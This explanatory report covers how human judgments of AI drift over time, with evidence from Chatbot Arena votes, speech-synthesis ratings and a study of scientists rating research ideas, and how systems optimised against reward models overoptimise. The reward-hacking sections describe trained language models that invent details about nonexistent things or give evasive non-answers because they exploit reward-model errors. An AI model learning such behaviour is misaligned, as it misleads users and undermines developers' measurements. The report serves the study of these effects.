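The trend persisted among repeat voters, whom the log identifies by a scrambled form of their network address. Among the 24,508 addresses with votes at least a month apart, rejection of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In a much smaller set of 11,642 votes, where the same address judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3. A family or an office can share an address, but it is hard to see why sharing would produce a steady rise.

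Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues looked at only the first recorded vote from each address and found that rejection rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. Someone who first voted in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than someone who first voted in May 2023. These people had no recorded history on the site, so most of them must already have been stricter when they arrived. Using other chatbots may have raised their standards, or the later arrivals may simply have been a more demanding group.

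*Adaptation-level theory*, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, would explain both results. It holds that people judge a thing against a reference level formed by all their experience of similar things. A connection that once seemed fine will feel slow to someone used to fast broadband. In the same way, someone who has spent months with better chatbots will think less of an old one, whichever site they used. A common theory of customer satisfaction, in which people compare a product with what they expected of it, fits less well because Arena voters didn't know which model they were judging.

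The results fit the theory, but they do not establish that better AI made people stricter. The log does not record what else people were using. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew over the same months, such as public criticism of AI or loss of novelty, would fit the results equally well. The changes in rejections around the arrival of strong new models do not settle the question either. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo took the top spot in April 2024, then jumped by 5 points around the release of GPT-4o a month later.

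Standards do not always rise. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated an unchanged research idea 0.44 points higher in a later round than in an earlier one.

### How far the ranking held still

The additional "both are bad" votes came almost entirely from decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the remaining decisive votes, and this share showed no trend between January and August 2024. The margin of error allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those months, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points. This pattern is consistent with a level shift.

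Early in the period, the stronger model's share of decisive votes on the same pair fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 onwards, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. A straight line fitted to the whole period misses the early drop and shows a slight rise.

Only about 8 percent of the votes come from 2023, and they cover a small set of early models, so chance or an unusual first month may explain much of the drop. Voters may also have become less careful, which would push the stronger model's share towards one half. The stability of relative verdicts is therefore well supported for about seven months of 2024 but in doubt before that.

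Even a flat average can hide changes in people's priorities. Suppose voters come to prefer shorter answers. A strong but wordy model might go from winning 70 percent of its decisive votes against a weaker rival to winning 60 percent, while a strong and concise model goes from 60 to 70. The average stays at 65 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such offsetting changes are possible. Their result shows that people kept choosing the generally stronger model about as often, but it doesn't show that they kept wanting the same things from an answer. Whether those preferences changed matters more for a system in training, because the training algorithm adjusts particular features such as length and tone.

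Rankings can also shift while the judges stay the same. In 2025, LMArena began letting people continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer passed on to two new models. It found that all of Google's Gemini models scored lower when these later rounds counted, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored noticeably higher. People were still comparing answers, but continuing a conversation from another model's answer was a different task from starting one.

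### A lost point in speech synthesis

Researchers who build speech synthesisers, programs that read text aloud, encountered shifting standards before Chatbot Arena opened. They usually test a synthesiser by asking listeners to rate recordings of it from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). The average rating is called the mean opinion score, and researchers long treated it as an absolute measure of quality. The field's main contest, the Blizzard Challenge, began in 2005. Its organisers published the recordings and the scores, so anyone could play the same recordings to new listeners years later.

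In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) retested systems from the 2013 contest. They chose the best example of each older technology and added four systems built with modern neural networks. The old systems scored a full point lower than in 2013, a quarter of the scale's range.

*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023), which later discussed the experiment, reports that the order of the old systems stayed the same. But two of them that listeners had clearly told apart in 2013 no longer differed significantly. Listeners seem to have rated the old systems closer together, near the bottom of the scale, because the test included much better voices.

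A larger re-rating also found that systems kept roughly the same order while their scores moved. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, put 187 systems into a single test with 304 listeners. The systems came mostly from contests between 2008 and 2020, and a few were recordings of real people. Within each contest, the old and new rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but the scores typically moved by a quarter to three-quarters of a point.

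The age of the scores does not explain which ones changed most. Scores from the 2008 contest typically changed by 0.33 points, and scores from a 2018 contest by 0.77. If listeners' standards had simply risen year by year, the oldest scores should have changed the most.

The 2023 experiment tested another explanation, *range-equalising bias*, which is listeners' tendency to use the whole scale however good or bad the recordings are. An earlier review of listening tests compared such a scale to a "rubber ruler" that stretches to fit whatever people measure with it. Cooper and Yamagishi started with the 187 systems and repeatedly kept roughly the better half until 11 were left, five of which were human speech. In the original test, no listener had given a recording from these 11 a score of 1, but many new listeners did when they heard only these 11. The score of the worst of the 11 fell by 1.28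 points, while the scores of a few of the best rose slightly.

The bias probably does not explain all of the 1.28-point fall. The original listeners were native speakers of Japanese, and the new ones were native speakers of English. The experiment also selected systems for their high original scores, so those that had scored well by luck would tend to fall in a second test. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that this system's original ranking was unreliable. The largest fall was already 1.05 points when half of the systems remained, and it did not grow steadily as the set shrank. Still, the biggest falls came at the bottom of each group and the top systems barely moved, as we would expect if the bias were at work.

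Narrowing the field also changed the ranking. The order of the top 11 systems in the final test had a correlation of only 0.31 with their original order. The original test had found significant differences in only 2 of the 55 pairs, and both of those held, so the rest of the original order was mostly noise. In the final test, listeners separated 25 pairs because they were now using the full scale for small differences. The speech studies are therefore good evidence that rankings of clearly different systems last, but they provide little evidence about close ones.

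Published opinion scores for Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesiser, have fallen over time. Its creators reported 4.53 in 2018, a 2020 study reported 4.20, and a 2022 study reported 3.01. The tests used different listeners, sentences and settings, so the scores do not show that anyone's opinion of the system changed. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers that opinion scores from separate tests cannot be compared. Researchers who want to claim an improvement should include the older systems in their own test.

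### Better company or the passage of time

When the 2013 systems' ratings fell by a point, listeners had nine more years of experience with talking phones and speakers, and the test also included better voices. If adaptation-level theory is right, the fall came mainly from the listeners' experience, whereas range-equalising bias would mean it came from the other recordings in the test. To separate these explanations, researchers need to repeat an old test using only its original recordings.

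*MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing whether listeners' standards change as synthetic voices improve. The researchers repeated 113 of Google's listening tests from the previous year with the same recordings and questions. Listeners in the rating tests heard only one system, so comparison with a better voice in the same test could not lower its score. The old and new scores differed by 0.015 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.021, and the researchers found no evidence of a decline.

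If the point lost by the 2013 systems had built up steadily over nine years, half a year would account for about 0.06 points, which is more than this margin allows. The comparison is rough because progress was not steady and Camp and colleagues deliberately chose a period too short for them to expect a fall. But it suggests that the main cause was the other systems in the test. Le Maguer, King and Harte later ran four experiments on the question. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of them worked, reports that the presence of both better and worse systems affected scores.

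The repeated tests also support using direct comparisons. Google's researchers often want to know which of two similar systems is better. The original and repeated results had a correlation of 0.98 when listeners compared the two systems directly, and 0.84 when listeners rated each system separately and the researchers subtracted one score from the other.

On Chatbot Arena, what people had just seen appears to matter less. The site chooses the models at random for each vote, so chance determines whether a voter has just seen a very strong model. If strong models immediately made others look worse, voters who had just seen one should have rejected more on their next vote. Chen and colleagues found no such effect. When the better model in the previous vote was 100 rating points stronger, rejection on the next vote was 0.11 points lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comparing voters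 with themselves gave a fall of 0.25 points, so if anything voters were slightly more lenient after seeing a strong model.

This is compatible with the speech studies. A listener in the narrowing experiment rated about 180 recordings from the same small group of systems, enough to learn the range and spread the scores across it. An Arena voter's previous vote was a single comparison, perhaps days earlier and on a different question. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a long run of strong models makes people stricter. They did find that, within the same month, people with at least ten earlier votes had a rejection rate 2.6 percentage points higher than others, but people who keep voting may differ from those who stop.

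Newcomers' votes are the clearest evidence that Arena's drift is more than an effect of what the site had shown people. People casting their first recorded vote have seen no other models there, yet the trend among first votes is nearly three-quarters as large as the overall trend. Slow adaptation to better AI elsewhere would explain this, and also why a single strong model makes no difference. But there would also be no short-term effect if better AI had no influence on people's standards.

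### Whether stricter judgments are mistaken

Range-equalising bias is close to a pure measurement error. If a voice scores 4 in a mixed test and 3 among the very best, the score is lower because listeners want to use the whole scale, and the voice is as useful as before. The score would probably recover if the researchers put some bad recordings back.

Stricter votes on Chatbot Arena may be justified, because whether an answer is good enough depends partly on the alternatives. In early 2023, a clumsy draft of a letter might have saved someone half an hour. Once a free chatbot could write a clean one, correcting the clumsy draft was a waste of time, and a person who rejected it was right about their own needs. Votes could also become stricter because people learned to check for invented facts, in which case the earlier, milder votes were the mistaken ones. Some of the added strictness may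 also be habituation, in which people stop being impressed by something that serves them as well as before, and the votes would look the same in all three cases.

Seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with the most data showed a significant rise in rejections, so a company that tracked any of those seventeen separately would have wrongly concluded that its model was deteriorating. A company needs a fixed standard to tell whether a system has changed, and it can approximate one by subtracting the trend in rejections of other frozen models. It should use the unadjusted figures to judge whether customers are satisfied today. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

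Approval of AI systems need not fall as standards rise. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, reports that "both are bad" votes in contests between the top 25 models fell from between 17 and 20 percent to about 12 percent after OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. They were at about 9 percent in the latest period shown. Chen and colleagues' data stop just before this decline. The two results are compatible because the top 25 kept changing while the frozen models did not. Models may have improved faster than standards rose, or standards may have levelled off. Gostev warns that people's requests and expectations have both changed since the early days, so we cannot tell from the decline alone which happened.

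Rising strictness among evaluators harms training most where a developer relies on a cut-off. Suppose a company trains a filter on labels from 2023 that mark answers as acceptable or not, then uses it to choose training answers for a new model. The filter will keep accepting answers that people would now reject, and training it on newer labels would make it stricter. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no cut-off, so it would stay accurate if people became stricter but still ranked answers in the same order.

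## What happens when a system is optimised against a fixed set of judgments

A reward model trained on comparisons can remain usable when evaluators become stricter overall, but it still predicts the judgments it learned from imperfectly. Developers use it to select or reinforce the highest-scoring answers, some of which score highly only because the model overrates them. Any harm from drift adds to the effect of these errors, so it helps to work out that effect first.

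### Why the highest scores contain large errors

Suppose a system writes 100 answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This is *best-of-n sampling*, here with n = 100. Each score has two parts:

score = true judgment + error

Suppose also that true judgments and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero across answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.75 respectively. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and their correlation with the true judgments is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

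The highest of 100 normally distributed scores lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.13 points here. Errors average zero across all possible answers, but the top-scoring answer usually has a positive error as well as high quality. Quality and error contribute in proportion to their variances, so 64 percent of the 3.13 points (2.01) reflects real quality and the other 1.13 points are error.

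Choosing from 10,000 answers instead raises the expected top score to 4.81 points, of which 3.08 reflect true quality and 1.73 are error. The gap between score and true quality has grown, but the chosen answer is still better than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that errors of this simple kind can never make true quality fall as the score rises, so any such fall must have another cause.

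If longer answers were usually better in the pairs that people compared, a reward model trained on those comparisons may learn that longer is always better. Training then pushes the system towards answers far longer than any in the comparisons, where the extra length is just padding. Length may also have accompanied quality only because people with more to say write more, and a system can write longer answers without having more to say. In both cases the reward model's errors are no longer random, because training moves the system towards the answers that the reward model misjudges most.

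### The rise and fall of true approval

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised summarising systems against a reward model to varying degrees, then asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

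Tracing the whole curve this way would take a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and recorded how the gold reward changed.

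They measured optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from *n*, using natural logarithms:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n sampling: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

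The coefficient *a* describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the formula for best-of-n sampling gives these results.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
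| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 2 and falls to zero at *d* = 4. The peak is broad, so choosing from 10 answers already gives most of the maximum gain, and choosing from 1,000 loses little of it. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the *d* at which it peaks, instead of twice.

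Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. However, they chose the formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models made the decline in gold reward gentler. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so the same KL value does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both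 methods.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the system closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of them on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 choosing between each system's summary and a human one. Quality again rose and then fell as the systems moved further from the starting model. When this movement was only loosely limited, systems often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning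 also fitted these results well. But the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

### Which errors training finds

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and looked at what the systems had learned. Their gold reward was the average score from two large reward models. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against small Qwen and Llama reward models of about equal accuracy, with a KL penalty throughout.

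The gold reward levelled off in these runs and hardly fell. But the reward-model score kept rising, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the plateau. By the end, 41 to 66 percent of the score's gain was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. In one run this share grew from 7 percent after 50 training steps to 39 percent after 600, and the gold reward stopped improving at about step 370. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

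The two reward models had different weaknesses, and the systems trained against them differed accordingly. The researchers asked the systems questions about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and novels, as well as ordinary factual questions.

| System | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
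| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen trained on the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Llama trained on the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen trained on the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama trained on the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, whether or not they were true. The Llama reward model favoured answers that appeared diligent, and systems trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Both reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so the errors a system learns depend on which model is used as the reward model as well as on the human judgments.

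Sycophancy, here the tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests, barely changed. The gold reward for such answers was much lower, but neither reward model penalised or rewarded the tendency, so training did not encourage it. Optimisation increases only the errors that raise the score, and a fault that the reward model fails to penalise does not necessarily get worse.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

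A developer with a fixed set of comparisons wants to know how far to push. Gao and colleagues found that more data moved the peak upwards but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence the developer allows, then the attainable gain grows roughly as

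√min(log *M*, *K*)

The proof uses a simplified world in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. For any request, a fraction *p* of the answers is relevant. The system receives the comparisons and has to choose a relevant answer.

The KL budget is one limit on how much optimisation can raise the reward. A system that has no information about the rewards will get an average one. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²), so a budget of *K* allows a gain of at most σ√(2*K*). This is where the square root in the earlier curves comes from.

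The data set the other limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the request. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the best guess for those is the average. The system therefore can't do better than choosing the best of about 2*pM* answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Together, the two limits give

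gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve this rate of growth. The developer picks about √(2*M*) answers and compares every pair of them once, which reveals their full ranking. The result holds for noisy choices too, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. If σ is 1 and one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given request, the ceiling is 3.6 with 30,000 comparisons, 4.2 with 300,000 and 4.7 with 3 million.

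They advise letting the KL budget grow in step with log(*pM*). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 units of KL, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from ten times as many answers. Nobody can measure *p* from a real dataset, so the advice covers how the budget should grow but not its exact size.

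In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. The researchers took 1,000 requests from LMArena's published conversations, generated 600 answers to each and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach on new requests, choosing from up to 8,192 answers.

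For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in *M* explained only 57.1 percent. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 percent, and it fitted very slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the larger reward models, the square root fitted better when the labels were noise-free. Growth was still slow when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth and weaker evidence for the exact formula.

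Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with reinforcement learning. They also increased *M* by adding new requests, always with 300 comparisons each, so their results may not apply to a developer who collects more comparisons on the same requests.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related theorem about much more capable systems. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a stand-in for the true reward will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information lets it improve on the present state of affairs. As in the experiments, an imperfect stand-in is useful up to a point that depends on how much it captures of what people want.

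### When a KL penalty fails

The limit of σ√(2*K*) relies on rewards being normally distributed, which makes extreme scores very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when rewards are *heavy-tailed* instead. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are a familiar example, and a single extreme value can dominate their average.

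A KL penalty is weak against such extremes because rare events add very little to the KL divergence. If training raises the probability of an answer from *q* to a small probability α, the divergence is roughly α log(α/*q*). Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one answer in a billion a score of 1,000. A system that produces this answer 1 percent of the time gains 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.15. If one answer in a billion billion gets a score of a million, producing it once in 100,000 attempts also adds 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, gaining 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

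Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the original system stays arbitrarily close to zero. Its answers are then almost always the same as before training, so people would see no improvement. The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not whether ordinary training would find one. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

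The reward models tested looked light-tailed. In one test, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. In a separate search for strings of text with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require more than 13 units of KL divergence, for an average gain of about 0.02 points. A better search might find worse cases, and future reward models may behave differently.

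If ordinary reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails probably don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In an extreme case, a reward model would judge very good and very bad answers perfectly and make large mistakes only about mediocre ones, so the highest scores would go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers. This explanation is not settled, because Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of quality and found that with light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect.

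Other penalties may handle heavy tails better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes one based on Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, which limits how far rare, high-scoring answers can raise the average score. For a broad class of heavy tails, capping this divergence keeps the rise in the reward-model score finite, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

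### Adding a change in people's preferences

The gold reward in the scaling experiments is a fixed model that gives the same answer the same score every time, so it has perfect test-retest reliability and never drifts. The curves therefore show how errors in copying a fixed set of judgments affect an optimised system, and they would look the same even if human preferences were changing rapidly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, which is that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what those people want.

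The example of 100 answers can be extended to include drift. The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with people's judgments today, so the chosen answer was 2.51 × 0.8 = 2.01 standard deviations better than an average one. Suppose that today's judgments have a correlation of 0.9 with next year's, and that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the way people's preferences change. Next year, the same answer's advantage will be

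2.51 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.81

The loss is 0.20, a tenth of the gain. Larger changes cause larger losses, as the table shows, but a pure level shift causes none.

| Change in judgments by next year | Advantage today | Advantage next year |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer rated half a standard deviation lower | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Mild reordering (correlation 0.9) | 2.01 | 1.81 |
| Strong reordering (correlation 0.5) | 2.01 | 1.00 |
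| New judgments unrelated to the old ones | 2.01 | 0 |
| Partial reversal (correlation −0.5) | 2.01 | −1.00 |

When drift reorders the judgments only mildly, the reward model's copying errors matter more than the drift. A perfect reward model would raise next year's advantage from 1.81 to 2.26, whereas preventing the drift would raise it only to 2.01. But no amount of data from this year can raise it above 2.26. As reward models improve, more of the remaining loss will come from drift, which a larger snapshot of this year's judgments won't reduce.

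Next year's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the change in people's preferences. If the reward model overrates long answers while people are growing tired of them, the two are negatively correlated, and a correlation of −0.5 reduces next year's advantage to 1.48. If people are instead starting to like what the reward model overrated, and the correlation is +0.5, the advantage rises to 2.13 and the system looks better next year than it does today. A steady decline or improvement in approval therefore doesn't show how much people's preferences have changed.

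Harder selection increases the absolute loss from drift. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the advantage is 3.08 today and 2.77 next year. The proportion lost stays at a tenth, so in this simple model the developer should still select as hard as possible. Real training can do worse, because it can push a feature such as length to an extreme that people barely tolerated when they made the comparisons. A small change in taste could then lead people to mark answers down for a feature they had previously favoured.

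A developer using this calculation would need to separate drift from noise. If the same people's ratings in two different years have a correlation of 0.9, some of the shortfall from 1 is ordinary inconsistency that would also appear between ratings made a week apart. Only the rest, which is drift, reduces the value of a system tuned to the old ratings.

### Choosing a model by public vote

Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. This was a real case of best-of-n selection, with whole models in place of answers and human votes in place of a reward model. Singh and colleagues found another 16 Meta variants on the site's leaderboard for images.

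A variant can rank first because voters prefer it or because it was lucky in its votes. To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between its two entries. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of choosing the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from 10 in a summary box. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

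LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test variants and that it had helped Cohere test nine. The two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error. LMArena also argued that the simulated gains depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. In LMArena's own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the top-scoring variant would score only about 11 points too high. Fresh votes would then remove this advantage.

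The two sides were partly measuring different things. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, states that the advantage due to luck is proportional to √(log *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of variants and *n* is the number of votes for each, so it grows very slowly with more variants and shrinks with more votes. By this formula, 50 variants with 1,000 votes each would give an advantage of about 19 points instead of 11. The identical models had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 such copies would also score about 20 points too high, which is enough to pass a few neighbours on the leaderboard but well short of 100.

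The simulation by Singh and colleagues also included real differences between variants. LMArena considers it legitimate for companies to benefit from these differences, because helping them find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair point about the chosen model, which would keep its lead when new people voted. But the leaderboard also compares companies, and a company that tests 27 variants and enters the best can overtake one that tests only one, even if the second company's models are generally stronger.

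New votes also can't show whether a variant that Arena's voters prefer is better for anyone else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, it improved greatly on Arena-style requests, with only limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it does not show how human voters would have responded.

Arena has since changed its rules, but its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants in private. If a company releases one of them, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. For models that appear on the leaderboard before their public release, the company must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. The new votes largely remove the luck from the winning variant's score, but the company still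 chose that variant because earlier voters preferred it.

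## A test with scientists: tuning an AI system to one round of ratings

Experiments with a fixed gold reward can't show how a tuned system performs when its judges' opinions change. That requires tuning a system to one round of human ratings and then asking the same people to judge again. Zhang, Wang and Chen did this with scientists at Duke University. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), they concluded that the gains from tuning to a single round of ratings were "transient rather than persistent". Their data are equally consistent with that conclusion and with the tuning never having helped.

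### Two surveys, three weeks apart

Sixty-three researchers from six departments, ranging from engineering to sociology, completed two surveys a median of 23 days apart. Each survey presented seven research ideas, six written by an AI system and one from a published paper. Participants rated each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and scored it on eight criteria, such as originality, clarity and ease of implementation. The two surveys produced 7,938 ratings in total.

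The idea from the published paper was the same in both surveys. It came from work close to the participant's field but written by other people, and a language model rewrote it in the same format as the AI ideas so that it would not stand out. It served as an *anchor*, an item that researchers keep unchanged and have people judge again. Because the idea did not change, any change in its rating must come from the person or the circumstances of the survey.

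The other six ideas came from GPT-4o, which first wrote 100 for each participant (members of a lab shared their adviser's set). Each idea combined a recent paper from the lab with a highly cited one. In half of the ideas, the highly cited paper came from another department. An automated evaluator then had a language model score every idea on the same eight criteria, took a weighted sum of the scores, and picked the three top-scoring ideas from each half.

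For the first survey, Zhang and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They gave a quarter of the total to originality, a quarter to how far the idea broke with established approaches, and the remaining half to the other six criteria. After the survey, they fitted the evaluator to the ratings of 41 faculty members in two steps:

1. For each criterion, they found the straight line that best converted the language model's scores into people's scores.
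2. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, to predict people's overall ratings from the eight converted scores.

The refitted evaluator picked six of the same 100 ideas for the second survey. On average, 2.78 of the six had also been in the first survey. The system that wrote the ideas did not change, so this was a small case of best-of-n selection in which only the selector was fitted to people's ratings.

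There was good reason to expect refitting to lead to better choices. How far an idea broke with established approaches had carried a quarter of the original weight, but it showed no detectable link to people's overall ratings. Refitting also raised the correlation between the evaluator's scores and people's first-round ratings from 0.19 to 0.32. The prediction error fell far more, from 15.35 with equal weights to 1.86. Much of that fall probably came from converting between scales, because people scored the criteria out of three or four and overall quality out of ten. This conversion does not change which ideas rank highest.

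By a rough calculation, refitting should have raised the ratings of the AI ideas by about 0.6 points. The best three of 50 normally distributed scores average 1.91 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation gives an expected advantage over a random choice of 0.37 standard deviations before refitting and 0.61 after. The difference of 0.24 standard deviations is about 0.6 points if ratings of the AI ideas varied as much as people's ratings of the repeated idea, which had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The true gain could be lower, because a correlation measured on the ratings used for fitting tends to be too high.

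### Subtracting the change in the judges

The AI ideas' average rating rose by 0.29 points in the second survey. With no other information, a developer could have reported this as progress. But the rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, although nobody had improved it. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted one change from the other, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

corrected gain = (change in AI ideas) − (change in repeated idea) = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

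The unrounded figure is −0.156, with a 95 percent interval from −0.766 to 0.454. After the correction, there is no sign that refitting the evaluator gave people better ideas.

The subtraction assumes that the AI ideas' ratings would have risen by the same amount as the repeated idea's if the evaluator had stayed the same. This would be true if people had simply become more generous towards everything. On Chatbot Arena, where voters became harsher, Chen and colleagues found that the drift was shared across models.

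At Duke, the assumption could fail because of familiarity. Everyone had seen the repeated idea before, but they had seen fewer than half of the second survey's AI ideas. If having seen an idea before added 0.44 points to its rating and nothing else changed, the repeated idea would rise by 0.44 points and the AI ideas by 0.44 × 2.78/6 = 0.20 on average. The subtraction would then give −0.24 for a new evaluator exactly as good as the old one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude familiarity effects.

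### Whether the judges drifted at all

The 0.44-point rise in the repeated idea's rating has a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so it could be chance. Individual ratings were very noisy, with a test-retest reliability of 0.586 for overall quality, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. One person's rating would have to move by 4.4 points out of ten before the change clearly exceeded ordinary inconsistency. Across the criteria, reliability ranged from 0.29 for clarity to 0.63 for social acceptability. None of the eight criteria showed a significant rise or fall.

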